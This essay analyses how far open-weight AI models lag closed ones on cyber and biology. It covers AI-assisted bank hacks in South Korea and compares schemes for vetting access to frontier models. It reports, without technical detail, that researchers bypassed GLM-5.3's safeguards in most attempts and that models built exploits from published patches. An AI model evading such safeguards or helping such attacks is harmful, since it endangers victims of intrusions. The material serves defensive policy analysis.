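Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On short tasks testing a single skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February 2026. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack, it did only as well as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

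The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind on cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open model for cybersecurity at the time. Epoch AI used different tests and a different model from the July estimate, so its figure doesn't mean the gap had widened since then.

In November, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Five months after the US government cut foreign nationals off from Mythos 5, anyone in the world could download a model that did about as well in these tests. But Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model by then, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

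Safeguards on open models also do little to prevent misuse. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Price is no obstacle either, since a long simulated attack cost AISI roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

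Estimates for biology are less precise. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. Overall, open models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This average could hide a much wider gap in some part of biology, and AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other fields.

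### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

In the fall of 2026, an attacker with little skill used easily available AI tools to break into South Korean financial companies. The break-ins came to light on September 30. A week later, officials knew of at least seven affected companies and 68,000 people whose data the attacker had exposed (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). According to the country's president, Lee Jae Myung, AI had made it possible "to hack with ease even without specialized skills". By October 22, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 companies affecting about 100,000 people (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*).

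CrowdStrike traced data thefts to servers that the attacker had left open to the internet, and published its findings on October 7 in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The main tool was ARTEX, a Chinese penetration-testing program, then open source, that directs a language model through the steps of a break-in. The servers also held session records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In one session, the user typed personal details that led CrowdStrike to suspect a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026).

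ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a commercial American model, for some Claude Code sessions. Claude Code can work with other companies' models, so finding it on the servers doesn't prove that Claude did the hacking. Coker reports that the attacker asked Claude for help finding Telegram groups that might buy the stolen data. *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike thought the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller.

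Stricter vetting at Anthropic would therefore probably not have stopped these attacks. Asked what AI had enabled the attacker to do, Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, told Moon "all of it." But he also blamed the victims' poor security. At several companies, the attacker got in through supporting systems, such as a service that loan brokers used to check applications, rather than through the core banking platform. The case is strong evidence that cheap models are good enough to attack weakly protected systems, but it doesn't show how they would do against strong defenses.

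Withdrawing the tool afterward did not solve the problem. By October 9, ARTEX's developer had made the project closed source and promised not to release any more public versions, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). Nearly seven weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still named ARTEX as the most prominent tool of its kind.

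*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) describes the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC had seen since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to tools like ARTEX "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their activity was noisy and easy to detect. The NCSC said ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Better basic security would therefore do more good against attacks like these than stricter vetting.

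### What defenders gain from a delay

Supporters of vetting reply that even a temporary lead lets defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, got early access to Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and better methods for directing models and filtering out false alarms.

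Developers of open models can also give vetted users a head start, though Z.ai's was much shorter. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A head start helps only if repairs reach users, and publishing a repair can reveal the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Loading a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords. Vetting therefore protects software that updates itself within hours more than it protects a hospital machine that nobody has updated in years.

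Another reply is that the best models matter most for the worst attacks. An attack on one of AISI's simulated corporate networks involves 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers such results weaker evidence than those from its short tasks because it has fewer of these networks, and they lack the active defenders of a well-protected company.

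*NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that on December 1 the NCSC warned of a "significant step up" after two AI models solved the hardest network AISI had built, which had no deliberately planted flaws. A week later, AISI reported that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 had completed its hardest network. If this was the same network, the strongest models could by then solve one that the best open model couldn't.

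Supporters also argue that inconvenience stops less skilled attackers. If a familiar chatbot refuses to help them, they may not know how to run another model, or may lose interest. This is plausible for impulsive amateurs, but the South Korean case is evidence against relying on it, since ready-made tools can spare a beginner most of the work. Attackers also teach each other. In June, users of Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

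### How the benefit shrinks as the gap closes

A simple mathematical model shows how these arguments fit together. All its inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured how often attackers succeed with each kind of AI model.

Suppose half of attackers rely on a restricted model and succeed 30 percent of the time. The other half use an open model and succeed 20 percent of the time. The average success rate is 25 percent. Vetting then pushes 70 percent of the restricted model's attackers to the open model, while the remaining 30 percent keep their access, perhaps through a false identity or a stolen login. The average falls to 21.5 percent:

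0.5 × (0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 20%) + 0.5 × 20% = 21.5%

Among 1,000 attackers, vetting prevents 35 of the 250 attacks that would otherwise succeed, or 14 percent. If a share *a* of attackers rely on the restricted model, vetting moves a share *v* of those to the open one. If attacks succeed at rate *r* with the restricted model and *o* with the open one, vetting lowers the average success rate by *av(r − o)*. Better vetting raises *v*, but it doesn't lower the success rate once *o* equals *r*.

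| Success with the open model | Average without vetting | Average with vetting | Share of successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.5% | 8.75% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| 20% | 25% | 21.5% | 14% |
| 25% | 27.5% | 25.75% | 6% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

The table fixes the success rate of attacks using the restricted model at 30 percent, but in practice both restricted and open models keep improving. If the rate rises to 50 percent with the restricted model and 40 percent with the open one, vetting still lowers the average success rate by 3.5 percentage points, although far more attacks succeed than before. To keep that benefit, the developer has to restrict each new model that extends its lead over open models. Continuing to restrict an old model after open models have matched it would only inconvenience honest users.

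The benefit of vetting depends on the target as well as on how many months the restricted model is ahead of the open one. Both models might succeed 90 percent of the time against a badly protected website, so vetting would prevent no successful attacks even if the restricted model were half a year ahead. The restricted model might succeed 5 percent of the time against a power grid, while the open model never does. Vetting would then cut the average success rate from 2.5 to 0.75 percent, preventing 70 percent of successful attacks.

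The calculation leaves out two of the benefits that supporters claim. If one in five displaced attackers gives up instead of switching, the average in the original example falls further, from 21.5 to 20.1 percent. If early repairs also make the open model less effective, they protect people from attackers who never tried to get the restricted model. But vetting also slows some defenders down, so flaws they would have repaired stay open longer.

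### Where the gap is wide enough

Vetting matters little for routine break-ins because the gap between open and frontier models is already small for this kind of work. Open models can find a known type of flaw in a neglected website, and criminals use them to do so. A developer that blocks unvetted users from such work mostly burdens defenders.

The case for vetting is stronger when the task is finding new flaws in heavily tested software or running long attacks on well-defended networks. The best models still seem to do things in these areas that open ones can't, and the organizations at risk often have the staff to use a head start. But the latest estimates suggest the lead lasts only about half a year, so defenders who take longer than that to install fixes will gain little from it.

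In biology, a delay of a few months allows less preparation, because vaccines take longer to develop and distribute than software updates. But the harm could be so great that even a small reduction in risk would be worth a lot. If vetting lowered the yearly chance of an attack causing $1 trillion in damage from 0.10 to 0.09 percent (invented figures), it would prevent an average of $100 million in damage a year. Vetting can achieve such a reduction only by restricting help that open models can't yet give, such as solving a problem that has stalled an experienced scientist. Restricting access to textbook facts or to advice that GLM-5.2 already provides adds little protection.

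## Proposed vetting schemes and how to test them

Most published designs for vetting AI users apply stricter checks to more dangerous capabilities. They differ on who should do the checking, and few describe how to test whether the checks work.

### Vetting by the developer

In the plan from Shah and colleagues, the developer vets applicants itself. It asks for a statement of intended use and a government ID, searches terrorist lists and news reports for the applicant's name, and reviews the applicant's past queries. A long history of harmless queries is useful evidence because an attacker can't produce one quickly. But a patient attacker could still build one, and a new customer has no history.

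The plan includes two ways to keep dangerous abilities from unapproved users. The developer can give all users the same model and check for approval only when they ask for something dual-use, or it can remove the ability from the public model and let approved users use a separate, complete version. The first option lets more people use the best model, but it fails whenever the software doesn't recognize a dangerous request. The second works only if the ability is really gone, and techniques for removing abilities are still immature. Wybitul also considers it impractical to maintain dozens of models for different sensitive subjects.

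Wybitul proposes that developers accept credentials people already have, which saves effort and money because someone else has already done the checking. For moderately sensitive biology, a developer could use a commercial identity service or ORCID, a registry that gives researchers a permanent identifier, at a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. For the most sensitive topics, it could require a government certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. But anyone can register with ORCID, and a biosafety certificate is evidence of training, not of good intentions. Some countries also don't issue such certificates, so Wybitul suggests manually approving their researchers in the meantime.

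The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, focuses more on what defenders need. In 2025 it proposed "differential access", which it describes in Lawfare as a way to give defenders an advantage in cybersecurity. A developer would promote weaker capabilities widely, offer stronger ones to vetted defenders, and limit the strongest to a few. It would choose defenders by how well they can protect their access and how many other people depend on them. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer could run simulated attacks on a defender's systems and share the results without giving the defender the model.

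IAPS researchers Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that today's programs do too little to turn access into better security. They point out that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and that a hospital can't keep shutting down its systems to install patches. They want the US government to negotiate access for federal agencies and infrastructure operators, including to cheaper models. Anthropic's October program for critical infrastructure, which includes on-site engineers, partly addresses this criticism. R Street's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* goes further and argues that finding and fixing flaws is a better strategy than restricting the leading tools.

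### Managed access to biological tools

Some AI tools train on biological data instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to design proteins or predict how a virus will behave. Their developers are often small university groups that publish the whole model. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for NTI, sort these tools into four risk levels. The checks depend on the level and on whether the user downloads the model or only sends it requests through an API:

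| Risk level | Example | To use it through an API | To download it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether two proteins interact | No check | No check |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, untested in the laboratory | No check | Confirmed contact details and a relevant affiliation |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene therapy virus that evade immunity | Confirmed contact details and a relevant affiliation | Also an ID check or a call, and evidence of scientific work |
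| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Also an ID check or a call, and evidence of scientific work | Also proof of a specific project, such as a grant |

API users face lighter checks because the host can monitor them and cut them off. This is sensible if the host does monitor them, but a small laboratory with high staff turnover may struggle to do so. Downloads at the highest level are the weakest part of the framework, because one careless scientist could release the model permanently. Carter and Butchello suggest a license that forbids sharing or, more securely, a protected system in which scientists can work with the model but not copy it.

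Even the strictest checks in this framework are lighter than those DNA sellers often apply to hazardous orders. The sellers' checks can include a biosafety officer's signature. The framework's justification is that a design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. That is true, but lighter checks leave much of the protection to DNA sellers, nearly all of which shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in a 2023 test.

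The framework had little practical testing when it appeared. Yassif, of NTI, wrote the following month that the organization would next define the risk levels more clearly and help build a platform to demonstrate managed access. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access for its own vaccine design platform. Hosting a model costs money, so Carter and Butchello want funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that general-purpose AI may increasingly help people rebuild restricted biological tools from published research. If that happens, restricting a specialized tool will achieve little unless developers also restrict such help from general models.

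### Universities that vouch for their scientists

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that researchers apply for access to AI tools through their own university, company or hospital. The institution would confirm who the researcher is, check government exclusion lists and vouch for the planned use. The company hosting the tool would decide which institutions to trust and demand more of them for riskier tools. It would also screen the tool's output and look for behavior that doesn't fit the stated purpose, but a person would have to review the case before anyone lost access.

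The main advantage is that a university knows its scientists far better than an AI company does. Independent researchers can apply if an institution sponsors them, but those without contacts may not find a sponsor. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a state could set up a front institution and that a genuine employee could gradually misuse the tool. An institution can also fail to follow up on warning signs, as Ivins's employer did.

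Institutions that repeatedly vouch for the wrong people could lose access for all their researchers. That would give them a reason to check carefully, but also a reason to hide misuse. A university with 500 approved scientists might quietly dismiss one who misused the model rather than report the case and risk the other 499 losing access. The host could reduce this temptation by being more lenient with institutions that report their own cases.

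### Access for outside evaluators

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) covers outside experts who test models for developers. Customer vetting programs don't cover them, even though the Mythos leak came through a contractor who did this kind of work. They may also receive versions without the usual safeguards, so their logins can be more dangerous than a customer's.

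The RUSI report, which Google supported, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It rates six types of access against seven security risks, including stolen credentials and access that continues after the job ends. Someone who only sends questions to a model poses different risks from someone who can inspect its internal workings. The report also assigns each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both, so fewer tasks should be missed. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends temporary accounts that expire automatically, a practice used in other industries. Such accounts would also suit customers with short projects, because nobody has to remember to remove them.

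### Rules set outside the company

Four Comcast employees argue in an article for Aspen Digital that AI companies should not decide alone who gets early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. No company knows all the software that power grids, banks and telephone networks depend on, so it will overlook some important defenders. A company with secret criteria can also favor one competitor over another. They call for public rules on who is eligible, what participants must do, who gets access first, who coordinates the process, and what happens to people who break the rules.

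This proposal is modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the software's maker time to fix it. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because access to an AI model lets a company search for flaws in everyone's software, whereas a disclosure tells the maker about one flaw in its own. Comcast runs a large communications network and would probably be eligible for access, so its staff have an interest in widening it.

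In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that national AI safety institutes or similar bodies control access to AI systems. They divide systems into three tiers, for learning, for research and development, and for the most capable systems. Each system goes into the highest tier indicated by any one of its abilities, independence, field of use or stated purpose. Only vetted organizations could use the top tier, which would restrict far more people than current programs do. For example, a novelist can now use a frontier model whose safeguards block dangerous biology, but under this plan could lose access to the whole model.

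The designs differ on four main choices:

| Design | Who vets | What they examine | How access changes with danger | Who answers for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Developer | Person, stated use, past queries | Extra check for dual-use abilities | User, through penalties such as a ban |
| Wybitul | Developer, using existing credentials | Person | Stronger credential for riskier subjects | Identified user |
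| IAPS | Developer, with a larger government role | Organization's security and importance | Open, managed or mostly closed | Largely unspecified |
| Carter and Butchello | Tool's developer or host | Affiliation, then person, then project | Four levels, stricter for downloads | User, under a license |
| Feldman and colleagues | Scientist's institution; possibly the state for the riskiest tools | Institution, person, planned use | More trusted institutions for riskier tools | User and institution, through lost access |
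| Hurel and colleagues | Developer | Evaluator and type of access | Controls matched to each risk | Developer, evaluator or both |
| Aspen Digital | Not settled; public rules | Organization's importance | Access in phases | Participants, under penalties set in advance |
| Toh and Jain | Regulator or safety institute | AI system, then user and purpose | Three tiers | Identified user or organization |

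The designs are vaguest about liability. Taking away a university's access punishes it but doesn't compensate the victims of an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that the law clarify when developers are liable, so that they have a reason to choose good safeguards themselves. Whoever does the vetting should probably be liable for part of the harm caused by a careless approval. Otherwise, a developer could hand the vetting to a university or a shared body and lose its reason to be careful.

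### One vetting body or many

A shared vetting body would give an attacker fewer chances to be approved. If five developers each run their own check, each check catches 80 percent of attackers, and their mistakes are unrelated, an attacker who applies to all five has a 67 percent chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵). A single shared check of the same quality would approve the attacker 20 percent of the time. The shared check could also be better, since the money for five $300 reviews would cover one $1,500 investigation.

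Honest applicants would fare worse under a shared body. If each check wrongly refuses 2 percent of them, almost nobody is refused by all five separate programs, but a shared body would shut 2 percent, or 400 people in 20,000, out of every program. In practice, separate developers look for similar evidence and make some of the same mistakes, so both differences would be smaller.

A shared body would also be a single point of failure. One bribed employee could approve an attacker for every company's models, and one break-in could expose the identity of every approved user. Separate programs limit the damage, although an attacker may need only one model.

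A shared blacklist is easier to set up than a shared vetting body. Feldman and colleagues propose such a blacklist to stop users banned for misuse from moving to another platform. But they leave appeals and review times to each platform, so someone banned by mistake could lose access everywhere and have to persuade every platform separately. A fairer list would give the reason for each ban, remove entries after a set time and have one place to appeal. Other platforms could treat an entry as a reason to look more closely, much as banks share suspicions without having to close the same accounts.

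The state could do some of this vetting better than any company because it can search criminal records and intelligence files. But it could reward political allies, or shut out foreigners as the US government did in June 2026. Foreign defenders would have particular reason to worry if a US body did the vetting. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) found that most countries already had no access to the strongest cyber models.

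Developers could instead share a standard but still decide for themselves whom to approve. RUSI calls for common benchmarks and processes because each company now sets its own rules for different groups. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a Google proposal for a body that would test models for up to 30 days before release, inspired by FINRA, the organization through which US brokers regulate themselves. A similar body could inspect vetting programs without approving applicants itself. Honest users rejected by one developer could then still apply to another, but so could attackers.

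### Undercover applicants

A direct way to test a vetting program is to send it impostors. Independent testers could recruit volunteers with genuine passports, register companies that do no security work, and apply for access. As in the shell company experiments, they would vary one detail at a time to learn what reviewers notice. They should also send honest applicants from small firms and poorer countries, because otherwise a program that refused everyone would get a perfect score.

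Testers need far more applications to show that a check works than to show that it fails. If none of 100 impostors gets through, the true approval rate for impostors could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 300 impostors, that limit falls to 1 percent.

An entry tier could reasonably be said to fail if it approves more than one impostor in 20. At that rate, an attacker would need about 20 attempts on average to be approved, which a criminal group could manage. The most dangerous tier should be considered to fail if it approves even one impostor. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a test of its trusted access program, though either may run one privately.

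### Audits of approved customers

An auditor can choose approvals at random and repeat the vetting from the beginning by calling the employer, confirming the certificates and asking for proof of the background checks the customer says it did. Random selection matters because a developer would choose files that are in good order.

An auditor could test a vetting program by checking a sample of its approvals. The program would fail if more than 1 percent of the sampled approvals rested on false or missing evidence. If 1 percent of all approvals have this problem, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no such approvals, while a sample of 300 has a 5 percent chance. The auditor should also sample refusals to see how many qualified people the reviewers turned away. An audit can't reliably find people who mean harm.

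*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues more broadly for outside assessment of leading developers' safety and security practices. No AI developer is known to have published a random audit of its customer approvals, and written promises are a poor substitute for one. Nvidia's safety framework, for example, lists KYC screening for "users with high output needs" among its protections, but Stelling and colleagues gave the framework zero for proof that these protections would be sufficient. Heavy use is also a poor sign of danger, since one short answer can do more harm than many routine ones.

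### Planted credentials

A developer can plant decoy API keys to test whether access spreads beyond vetted customers. With a customer's permission, it hides a non-working key among the customer's real ones. Legitimate programs have no reason to use the decoy, so any attempt to use it suggests that someone has been searching through the customer's stored credentials. The developer can then replace the real keys before that person uses them.

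Decoys don't reveal a user who knowingly lends a login. To test for this, an undercover tester with an approved account could share it with a colleague in another country and record how long both can keep using it. The colleague should also try connecting through the tester's own computer, as a determined attacker would.

A program would fail if nobody investigated the use of a decoy key, or if obvious sharing continued for more than a day. For the most dangerous capabilities, even a day would be too long. Anthropic has described real cases of stolen keys, but no AI developer is known to have published results from tests with decoy keys.

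### Refusals and appeals

If a developer published its refusal rates by country, type of applicant and reason for refusal, it would help outsiders see whom the program excludes, even though no single rate is correct. Carter and Butchello heard repeatedly in interviews that tests of legitimacy favor established, wealthy institutions, and these figures could show whether that is happening.

Appeals are more informative because a second reviewer examines the same case. If half of appeals succeed, the first reviewers are probably making too many mistakes. If none succeed, the applicants may all have been unsuitable, or the second reviewer may be copying the first. A program clearly fails if equally qualified applicants from different countries get very different results that the developer can't justify by risk, or if most appeals take longer than the project the applicant needed access for. Neither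 Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes these rates for its trusted access program.

Some honest users give up before they apply, so refusal rates don't count them. Wybitul suggests using partial rollouts to measure this loss. A developer could introduce a new check for a random tenth of users and compare the share who abandon their work with the share among the rest.

### Time from misuse to removal

Developers should measure removal time from the first harmful request, not from the first alert. If monitoring software takes nine days to detect an attacker and staff then close the account in an hour, the attacker has had access for nine days. Recording the times of the alert, the human review and the ban separately would show which step is slow.

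Real cases leave out the misuse that monitoring never finds, so testers could stage attacks from approved accounts on a network they own. Suppose they stage ten, and the developer stops seven within two hours but never notices the other three. The average response time for those seven would look excellent even though the program missed 30 percent of the attacks.

The limit on removal time should depend on how fast the harm can happen. Intruders have taken over a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a program that takes a day to react would be too slow. In biology, no removal time is short enough if the safeguards let a dangerous answer through. Anthropic has published timelines for individual cases, but neither it nor OpenAI publishes typical or worst removal times. The test should continue after the ban, with the same tester applying again under a new company name, because even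 a ban imposed within an hour stops very little if the user can evade it in a day.
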